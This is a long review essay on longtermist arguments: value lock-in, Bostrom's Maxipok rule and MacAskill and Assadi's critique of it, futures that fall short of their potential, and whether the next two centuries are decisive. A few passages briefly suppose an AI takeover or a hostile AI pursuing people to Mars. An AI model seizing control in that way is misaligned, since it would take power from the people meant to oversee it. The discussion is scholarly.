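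Other writers add only limited support. Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but he calls it one of the two weakest points in his essay series and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. MacAskill takes his case for AI-run institutions from *AGI and Lock-in*. If that paper leaves out a source of drift, Karnofsky and MacAskill have probably missed it too.

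Trillion-year stability is less likely to happen than to be feasible, because someone with enough power must also choose it and succeed. Suppose that it has a 20 per cent chance of being feasible and that, if it is, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will choose it and succeed. The probability that it happens is then 2 per cent. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to choose it and succeed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that its builders couldn't later change.

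Even people who care about the far future have a reason not to try to lock in today's best guesses forever. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argues that this risks making errors permanent before anyone can see them. But the people in power may not share this worry. MacAskill also points out that a government of any kind might fear what would replace it. For example, liberals might not want to risk a future fascist regime, or fascists a liberal or communist one.

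Persson and Savulescu accept that values could become permanent but doubt that concern for the far future will be one of them. They argue that this concern would first have to become a leading ideal throughout the world, which is unlikely while people favour themselves, their families and the near future. To remedy this, they propose changing human motives, including by biological means.

This is an objection to one particular set of values becoming permanent. But human partiality could make a selfish form of lock-in more likely, because rulers who mainly want to protect themselves and their families don't need the whole world to adopt an abstract ideal.

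MacAskill sees a paradox in trying to stop values or governments from becoming permanent, because doing so may require making some institutions permanent. For example, a society might need a lasting commitment to tolerance to stop one group from imposing its values on everyone else forever. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society also lets intolerant groups grow, and that one of them might eventually win.

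## Do possible futures divide into very good and nearly worthless ones?

A permanent government could pursue almost any goal, so permanent futures could range from terrible to wonderful. Many longtermists still sort futures into just two kinds, those with an existential catastrophe and those without one. Bostrom based a rule he calls Maxipok on this division. Under Maxipok, anyone acting for the good of the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, but he also wrote that for utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

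In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but pointed out that many kinds of action might affect it and that Bostrom's argument gives no special reason to choose the ones that reduce existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi make a similar objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* and work out what would have to be true for Maxipok to be right.

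### When does reducing existential risk make things worse?

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid it, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. Compared with the baseline b, an action x changes expected value by

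ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

They call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The strong world government described earlier removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. Its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net effect is a loss of 4 per cent of the value of a good future, yet Maxipok recommends forming the government. It would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that Maxipok can go wrong but not how often it does.

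The example also depends on what a loss of 5 per cent means. If a surviving civilisation can only be worth 100 or nothing, the government could lower the average by 5 per cent only by giving survivors a 5 per cent chance of a worthless future, which counts as an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then fall from 99 to 95 per cent, and applying Maxipok would correctly lead us to reject the government.

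So Maxipok holds if there are no middling futures, and Dichotomy is roughly the claim that there are none. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution whatever we do, with one peak near zero and the other at some very high value. If people can change the chance of catastrophe, and if differences within each peak are tiny compared with the gap between them, nearly all the good an action can do comes from its existential impact.

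They also make Maxipok precise, as the claim that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's rule of thumb, which could be useful even if it sometimes failed. Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in value.

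### Do good societies converge on the best one?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, while a worse one would end up close to zero.

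Ord seems to hold a similar view. He guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. Michael Dickens points out in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* that this leaves almost no probability for a future that avoids catastrophe but falls well short of the best, unless Ord counts such a future as a catastrophe.

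MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid learning it because he realises it would change his goals and he wants to keep them. Competition couldn't correct him, because he has no rivals. Even without a dictator, people might have mistaken moral beliefs, put themselves first, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from doing what they think is right.

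A better argument for convergence is based on wealth. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y the number she spends on doing good. Another dollar for herself adds 1/x, which shrinks as she spends more on herself, while another dollar for doing good always adds one millionth. She therefore spends her first million on herself and everything after that on doing good. She gives away half her money if she has $2 million and 99.9 per cent if she has $1 billion. If most people care even slightly about morality, a rich enough civilisation might spend nearly everything on doing good.

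But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth either. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. If many people want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy more than one of them. Moral desires can also be for the wrong things, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine people building endless temples to a favoured god. The argument from wealth is good evidence that most resources will go towards satisfying desires that never fade, but it doesn't show what those desires will be.

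People who want to do whatever is right, rather than serve a particular cause, might still come to agree by sharing evidence and arguments. But they could agree on something false, and people devoted to one god or nation would have less reason to change their minds.

### Does goodness have an upper limit?

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would probably see this as close to the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi share the intuition that we shouldn't give it up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future, however good.

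One explanation is that value always rises with total wellbeing but has an upper limit. For example, the value of the future might be tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units. A civilisation with a W of 1 would then achieve 76 per cent of the maximum value, one with 2 would achieve 96 per cent, and one with 3 would achieve 99.5 per cent. A civilisation with a million times more wellbeing could add only the last 0.5 per cent. Nearly every large, happy civilisation would therefore be about equally good, as Dichotomy requires. An upper limit would also explain why it seems reasonable to refuse to make a large, certain sacrifice for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward.

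However, the limit would have to fall within a narrow range. Most good futures would fall far short of it if it were too high, and if it were too low, the world would already be close to it and a long future could add little value.

An upper limit on value would also, strangely, make the value of helping people today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many happy aliens there are. If there are a great many happy aliens, humans can change total wellbeing only slightly, and a smooth curve relating wellbeing to value is almost straight over so small a change. Twice as much extra wellbeing would then be about twice as good, as if there were no limit, and a huge human civilisation would again be far better than a small one.

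Suffering causes a worse problem. Imagine the solar system is going to support vast numbers of beings in agony. We could use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi find this fairly plausible, and they think any hell could be made twice as bad by making it much bigger. There would then be no limit to how bad a future could be, and futures could range from neutral to unimaginably terrible. The best thing we could do might be to make a terrible future less terrible.

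If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit of value, it might even be better for humanity to die out. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and filling them all with suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Any chance of this above one in 10^22 would make humanity's survival bad on average, and Maxipok would be the wrong rule.

Even if beings could normally end their own lives, captors could keep them alive in such a hell, for example to extort something from others by torturing them. Nobody can be sure that the chance of this is below one in 10^22. A defender could instead accept a lower limit on value as well as an upper one, but would then have to say that once enough beings are suffering, ten times as many would hardly be worse.

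### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true because one way of using resources is vastly better than almost everything else. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computation produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. Making valorium would give a civilisation a future so good that making anything else would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

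To make the claim precise, they consider all the ways future people are likely to use resources. They set aside the harmful uses and any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. They claim that the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the very best ones.

People don't arrange matter at random, so the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't show that possible futures divide into very good and nearly worthless ones. General Motors reliably makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

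The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about moments of bliss connected with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work this way too. Both patterns could be real. Holding a newborn might be far better than eating ice cream, while holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one.

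MacAskill and Assadi also ask you to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, with the rest of the ten years worth nothing to you. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the full ten years is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best so far.

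This is weak evidence, because nobody has had the best possible experience. Evolution may also have given us unusually limited joys. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a minute but can't gain anything comparable that quickly, so terrible pain is easier to cause than rapture. Different beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains. And if value includes things like the appreciation of beauty, it is hard to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows about minds unlike ours.

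### What if different groups share the universe?

Even if valorium exists, some groups might make it while others don't. If the groups that make it control 30 per cent of all star systems, and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth 30 per cent of the best possible one. A different share would give a different value, so futures could fall anywhere between the two peaks. Raising the share from 30 to 31 per cent would add 1 per cent of the best possible future's value without making extinction any less likely.

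If value has an upper limit, 30 per cent of the universe could be enough to get close to it. But this avoids the problem only if the other groups don't create suffering on a large scale.

Dichotomy might still hold if there are very many groups. Suppose a million groups of equal size each have an independent 30 per cent chance of making valorium. Their total share will almost always be between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent, so nearly every surviving future will be worth about 30. There would again be two peaks, one at zero and one at 30. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the peaks. If changes in culture or education before the groups separated could raise every group's chance to 35 per cent, every surviving future would improve. Groups with a shared history also probably wouldn't have independent chances.

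### Does uncertainty blur the two peaks?

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, suggests that uncertainty is perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy. If you think there is a 50 per cent chance that futures can only be worth 0 or 100, and a 50 per cent chance that their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, you should give a 40 per cent probability to a future worth between 10 and 90. Averaging a two-peaked distribution with a flatter one adds probability to the values between the peaks.

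This objection fails if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose futures are worth either 0 or 100,000 if it is true, and between 0 and 100 if it is false. On the combined scale, everything from 0 to 100 lies in the bottom 0.1 per cent, so there are still only two peaks.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore ask whether any reason for believing Dichotomy would also raise the stakes. One might think that societies will converge only if there are objective moral facts, and that how we use the universe matters much more if there are. They reply that objective morality doesn't make convergence likely, because people could know the facts and ignore them. They also argue that a reasonably low upper limit on value doesn't raise the stakes, because it doesn't make the best futures better under any of the ways they consider of comparing value between moral theories.

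Valorium is the difficult case because the result depends on how we compare value across moral theories. If we assume that all theories agree on how bad it is to stub a toe, the best futures are far better on a theory with valorium than on one without it, and the distribution still has two peaks. If we assume instead that all theories agree on the gap in value between the best possible future and a worthless one, valorium doesn't increase how much is at stake. Philosophers haven't agreed on which method is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

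MacAskill and Assadi object that the stubbed-toe method leads to fanaticism. A theory on which valorium is 100,000 times better than ordinary uses would outweigh one on which it is 1,000 times better, unless we were at least 100 times more confident in the smaller figure. A theory with a figure of ten billion would probably outweigh both, and the figures can keep growing without limit, which leaves the expected value of the best use undefined. This is a good reason to distrust the method. But if no method is reliable, we don't know what the combined distribution looks like, so we can't use uncertainty to show that Dichotomy is false. The objection about sharing the universe doesn't have this weakness.

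### Could a weaker claim support Maxipok?

Maxipok would not need Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. But a sceptic who thinks that everything short of extinction eventually fades must think that tyranny does too, and permanent tyranny is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this scepticism supports only the narrower rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. That rule gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, because a civilisation of AI systems built by humans would also originate with humans.

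A more promising defence makes a weaker claim. Perhaps some possible futures are middling, but most of the things that could be locked in and would predictably make the future worse would remove more than 90 per cent of its value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

Suppose there are ten equally likely bad lock-ins. Nine would each reduce the future's value by 95 points out of 100. The tenth, a division of space between a good civilisation and a worthless one, would reduce it by 50. The nine account for 855 of the 905 points at risk, so considering only existential catastrophes is a respectable rule of thumb here, since it overlooks less than 6 per cent of the total.

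The overlooked lock-in might still be the best one to work on. If the same effort would reduce its probability by twice as much, working to prevent it would do slightly more good than working to prevent one of the others (2 × 50 against 95). The weaker claim also covers only changes for the worse, so it leaves open whether people could raise the value of an otherwise mediocre permanent future from 20 to 30. Nobody has a way to measure how much value a given lock-in would destroy, so the claim rests mainly on intuition.

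### How easy would it be to miss most of the value?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give that intuition some support in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They define a eutopia as a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve, and a mostly-great future as one at least 50 per cent as good. They compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. This essay is about how small the island is, and another covers how well people will navigate.

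Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with serious moral failings, such as slavery or the subjugation of women. Often it wasn't obvious at the time that these practices were wrong, even to their victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the world is in a moral catastrophe today too, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. A rich and happy future society could make an equally serious mistake without noticing.

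A future society might stay in one solar system when a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times better. It might treat digital minds as property. Or it might give them full voting rights, and humans might soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important. It might fill space with machines that feel only bliss. That could be close to the best possible future if conscious experience is all that matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also requires friendship and knowledge.

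Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future is the product of many such factors. If there are five factors and a civilisation scores 80 per cent on each, it achieves only 33 per cent of the possible value (0.8^5). With ten factors, it achieves 11 per cent. This makes mostly-great futures rare, but only if the factors do multiply. The number of people and their average wellbeing plausibly multiply, at least if total wellbeing is what matters, but the loss of natural beauty might only subtract from an otherwise excellent future.

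They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. It implies that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful, though they add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has some reason to think the island is larger than the paper claims.

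If they are right, survival alone achieves little. MacAskill illustrates this by supposing that we have an 80 per cent chance of survival, that the future is worth 10 on average if we survive, and that the best feasible future is worth 100. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, 36 times as much.

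But an average of 10 could arise in different ways. If every surviving future is worth 10, Dichotomy fails as a case for Maxipok, because all 72 points are trajectory impact. If one surviving future in ten is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing, the worthless ones are existential catastrophes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 8 per cent, and turning a worthless future into a great one counts as existential impact. Maxipok would be right, but following it would mostly mean influencing what survivors do rather than keeping them alive.

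### Could civilisation survive and achieve little?

Dickens argues that we should take seriously the disappointing future in which civilisation carries on much as it does now. The population levels off at around 10 billion, everyone becomes rich by today's standards, people are somewhat happier, and nobody ever settles another planet. Wild animals continue to suffer, perhaps so much that suffering outweighs happiness overall. People who work on existential risk usually focus on extinction and sudden disasters, so they might do little to prevent this future.

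Dickens gives several reasons to expect the future to be disappointing. Life has improved mostly for those who could trade with others, and neither animals nor people who don't yet exist have anything to offer in exchange. People also often fail to live up to their own values. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, but only about 5 per cent of people are vegetarian. Settling other planets also offers few obvious economic rewards. Dickens finds these arguments plausible but not strongly compelling, and he deliberately leaves out the arguments on the other side.

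He also imagines that humanity is equally likely to go extinct, stay on Earth or settle the galaxy, and that settling the galaxy is a trillion times better than staying. He says that preventing humanity from staying on Earth would then be a trillion times better than preventing extinction. But this is true only if people saved from extinction would always stay on Earth. If they were as likely to settle the galaxy as to stay, preventing extinction would raise the chance of settling the galaxy from a third to a half. Preventing humanity from staying on Earth would raise it no higher if half of those futures ended in extinction instead.

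Dickens surveyed members of a Facebook group for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, and received 12 responses. On average, they gave a 19 per cent chance that humanity will achieve its potential and a 39 per cent chance that it will survive without falling into dystopia but never achieve it. Answers to each question ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more. The survey shows that some people familiar with these debates don't dismiss the possibility of a disappointing future, but we can't estimate its likelihood from 12 volunteers.

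His own rough estimates are a one in six chance of a future that is fairly good but not nearly as good as it could be, and a one in 50 chance that civilisation achieves its potential. The fairly good future is about eight times as likely, which seems to contradict Dichotomy. But "not nearly as good" could mean 30 per cent of the best possible value, which would put this future between the two peaks. It could also mean a millionth, which would put it with the nearly worthless futures, even though the people living in it might be happier than anyone alive today.

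## Are the next two centuries likely to be the decisive ones?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He later called our time "the hinge of history" and said that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk Parfit did give one reason: a single disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet.

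In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and quickly gains the power to destroy itself. Some species limit what they do and survive this "time of perils", while others die out. Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice*, where he puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, compared with about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. These figures are judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions of technological species to check them against.

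According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. The fall matters as much as the current danger because, if the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, leaving no long future for our time to decide.

### How much does the shortness of 200 years count against it?

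If humanity lasts a million years, it has 10,000 centuries. If the decisive moment is equally likely to come in any of them, the chance that it comes in the next two is 0.02 per cent. This is a prior, a probability we assign before looking at particular evidence. To raise it to 10 per cent, we would need evidence about 550 times as likely to turn up if the decisive moment comes in those two centuries as if it doesn't. To raise it to 50 per cent, that ratio would have to be about 5,000.

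MacAskill makes a more demanding version of this argument. He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do by spending a given sum directly at that time rather than investing it, because he wanted to know whether people who care about the far future should spend now or wait. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so the case for waiting is strong unless the present offers exceptional opportunities.

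William MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he observed that longtermists in the effective altruism movement generally gave a similar claim more than a 10 per cent chance.

MacAskill sets the prior by treating each of us as a random member of the population. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so the prior chance that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If people settle even a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could follow us, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

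Raising the claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would require evidence roughly 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about three. The case for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in rests on informal arguments, and he doubts that these can be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

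MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the most important time ever, we have reason to suspect a mistake in our reasoning. We could make such a mistake because events around us are more vivid than distant ones, and because people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

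The philosopher Peter Singer has a similar worry. In an essay in Common Dreams (2021), he wonders whether the idea of a hinge of history is only the latest form of the delusion that humans are the centre of existence, though he grants that it could be true. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin used a grand goal for all of history to justify their crimes. He therefore prefers ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now.

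However, a tiny prior can be easy to overcome. If nuclear weapons were equally likely to first appear in any of 10,000 centuries, the chance of their appearing in the twentieth would be one in 10,000, but nobody doubts that they did, because people saw it happen. We can be just as sure that our time has nuclear weapons, fast growth and only one inhabited planet. Inferring from these facts that something permanent will happen soon is the weak step, and MacAskill's doubts about informal arguments apply most strongly to it.

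### Is every century equally likely?

Ord rejected the uniform prior in his reply to an early version of MacAskill's argument. Extinction can happen only once, so even if every century humanity reaches is equally dangerous, extinction is more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one.

We don't know how dangerous each century is, but we can estimate the risk with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the chance per period is constant and that, at the outset, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next two is 2/2,003, or about 0.1 per cent.

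Ord also suggested counting human lives instead of years, because a more populous century offers more opportunities for something decisive to happen. At least 100 billion people have lived so far. If the population stays near 10 billion and people live for 80 years, about 25 billion more will be born in the next two centuries. With billions of people as the unit, the rule gives 25/126, or about 20 per cent.

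| How we set the prior | Chance of the event in the next 200 years |
|---|---|
| Every century of the next million years is equally likely | 0.02% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries since the genus *Homo* appeared | 0.01% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting people ever born | 20% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries since industry began | 36% |

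Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which would roughly halve most of the figures from Laplace's rule.

MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He objects, among other things, that the answer depends on what we count and where we start, as the table shows. The method also implies that the most influential people very probably lived long ago, since it gives the first period a chance of one half. And it can produce inconsistent probabilities. If we give each of six ideologies a 20 per cent chance of taking permanent control in the next two centuries, the total is 120 per cent. MacAskill adds that nobody would use such a rule to estimate the chance of being the funniest or most beautiful person ever.

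That last comparison is weak because a funnier person can still be born after a very funny one, whereas extinction rules out everything that might have come later.

But Ord's rule gives a prior of anywhere from 0.01 to 36 per cent, depending on choices that nobody knows how to make. That range is too wide for the prior to settle the question.

### Does the argument assume that humanity survives?

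Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill discusses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes an astronomical number of future people, so if it were true, humanity would be certain to avoid extinction for a very long time, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is in doubt.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a serious risk of early extinction. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is more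 than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

The same correction applies to the figure of 0.02 per cent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out within 200 years and a 90 per cent chance that it lasts a million years. In the first case the decisive event falls within the next two centuries, so the overall chance of that happening is at least 10 per cent. The 10 per cent risk of extinction needs evidence of its own, but we can't dismiss that evidence by pointing to the million years ahead, because whether humanity will last that long is part of the dispute.

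### Will later generations have more influence than we do?

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. He knew nothing about asteroid impacts and could have done nothing about them, and he probably thought slavery natural. We would rather he had passed his money on to us than spent it trying to improve the far future himself. Even people in 1970 had never heard of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2200 may think of us much as we think of him, and we should pass our resources on to them.

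Mogensen replies that this mostly shows that we are more influential than earlier people, and is little evidence about whether influence rose steadily before us. He also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count a lasting change in society's values as direct spending. And a rise in the good that people can do by spending is no reason to wait if the good they can do by investing has risen just as fast.

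Using this argument against Parfit also has a problem, because MacAskill himself distinguishes an influential time from a pivotal one. A hunter-gatherer whose choices shaped the whole human future would have lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because he couldn't have used an opportunity he didn't know he had. The next two centuries could likewise be pivotal even if we understand them badly. For example, if a permanent government takes power in 2150, wiser people in 2300 will be too late to prevent it.

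MacAskill's conclusion is also closer to Parfit's than it first appears. He thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, and mainly denies that there is good reason to think they are alive today. Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries.

### What is unusual about the present?

MacAskill thinks we should considerably raise our estimate of our own influence because everyone still lives on one planet. If civilisation later spreads across the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that. The economy is small compared with what it might become, so any given sum is a larger share of it. Messages can also reach almost anyone immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star system would take four years.

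But this period could last much longer than 200 years. MacAskill thinks people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then within the solar system for longer still. If the period lasts 10,000 years, the next two centuries are only 2 per cent of it.

Rapid growth gives a tighter limit. Bostrom's doubling times already implied that it must end within ten thousand years, and Karnofsky reaches a similar result with growth of only 2 per cent a year, slower than the recent rate. After 8,200 years the world economy would be 1.02^8,200, or about 3 × 10^70, times as large as today. Nobody could reach another galaxy in that time even at the speed of light, and ours has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's.

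Economic output can grow without using more matter or energy. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50 per cent over twenty years while its energy use stayed level. But growth at today's pace would eventually require output equal to several world economies per atom, and it is hard to believe that efficiency could improve that much. Such growth will therefore almost certainly last for less than 1 per cent of the next million years.

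MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that our time is special. If particular inventions decide humanity's future, people are more likely to make one of them in a century when they are inventing quickly. Suppose we are certain that the decisive moment will come during this phase of rapid growth, and that it is equally likely at any time in the next 8,200 years. The chance that it falls in the next two centuries is then 2.4 per cent, 120 times the original 0.02 per cent. The calculation with atoms gives an upper limit on how long growth could last. If rapid growth lasts only another 500 years, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

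The argument that growth can't continue also doesn't show that anything permanent will happen when it stops. Output might level off because populations shrink or new ideas become harder to find. A world with a level economy could still change its governments and religions every few centuries, as farming societies did for thousands of years while growing very slowly. To show that the present is decisive, we need a reason to think that fast growth will bring about extinction or lock-in before it ends.

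### Would the danger pass?

The most common reason for thinking the next two centuries will be decisive is that new technology is dangerous. But if technology creates the risk, more advanced technology might create more of it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *High risk, low reward*, and argues that anyone who believes in a "time of perils", a temporary period of high risk, has to explain why the risk will fall soon and by a large amount.

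For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the average risk must be about 0.007 per cent a century. If the risk is 20 per cent now, it has to fall by a factor of nearly 3,000.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who still has to acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. If a government that now looks after 5 per cent of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. For each of the two largest countries, which have more than 15 per cent each, the number would grow less than sevenfold. He concludes that unity could lead governments to value reducing the risk at most 20 times as much, and that this is far too little. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

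His point about unity overlooks that countries build dangerous weapons partly because they fear each other, and that they would have less reason to build them in a united world. The risk could therefore fall by much more than a factor of 20. But a world government strong enough to achieve this might also be able to make itself permanent, in which case the time of perils would end in a lock-in.

Greater wealth might also make people more careful. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero quickly enough to leave humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

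Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has three doubts about it. The risks that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to cause an impact. And the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay. The first doubt is the most serious, because the model's results depend on safety work being able to keep up with the cause of the risk.

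Parfit and Sagan both gave settling other planets as their answer. It would protect people from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but on Ord's figures natural risks make up only about 1/1,700 of the total risk this century. MacAskill adds that astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. A colony on Mars would protect people much less from a hostile AI, which could follow them there, or from terrorists who sent a disease by spacecraft. Thorstad accepts that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. But people won't have such settlements for many millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

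He deliberately leaves aside the further possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every risk. So his paper shows that three popular arguments are incomplete, but not that the risk will stay high.

If the risk of extinction stays constant instead of falling after a time of perils, the next two centuries are still the most likely time for humanity to end. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of extinction in the next two centuries is 36 per cent. The chance is lower for any later pair of centuries because humanity might already be extinct by then. But with a constant risk that high, surviving the next two centuries would gain humanity only a few more centuries on average.

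### How much could be settled this century?

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. This could mean a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100, with nothing settled otherwise. It could also mean that the future becomes somewhat more predictable however the century goes. For example, if the future will be either good or worthless, with even odds today, the variance would fall by a third if the chance of a good future moved to either 79 or 21 per cent by 2100.

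MacAskill attributes most of the fall in uncertainty to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as one country gaining lasting dominance or the first settlers dividing up space. If the uncertainty disappeared evenly over a million years, each century would remove 0.01 per cent of it. His estimate for this century is more than 3,000 times that. He doesn't derive this estimate from a model, so his own earlier warnings about informal arguments apply to it.

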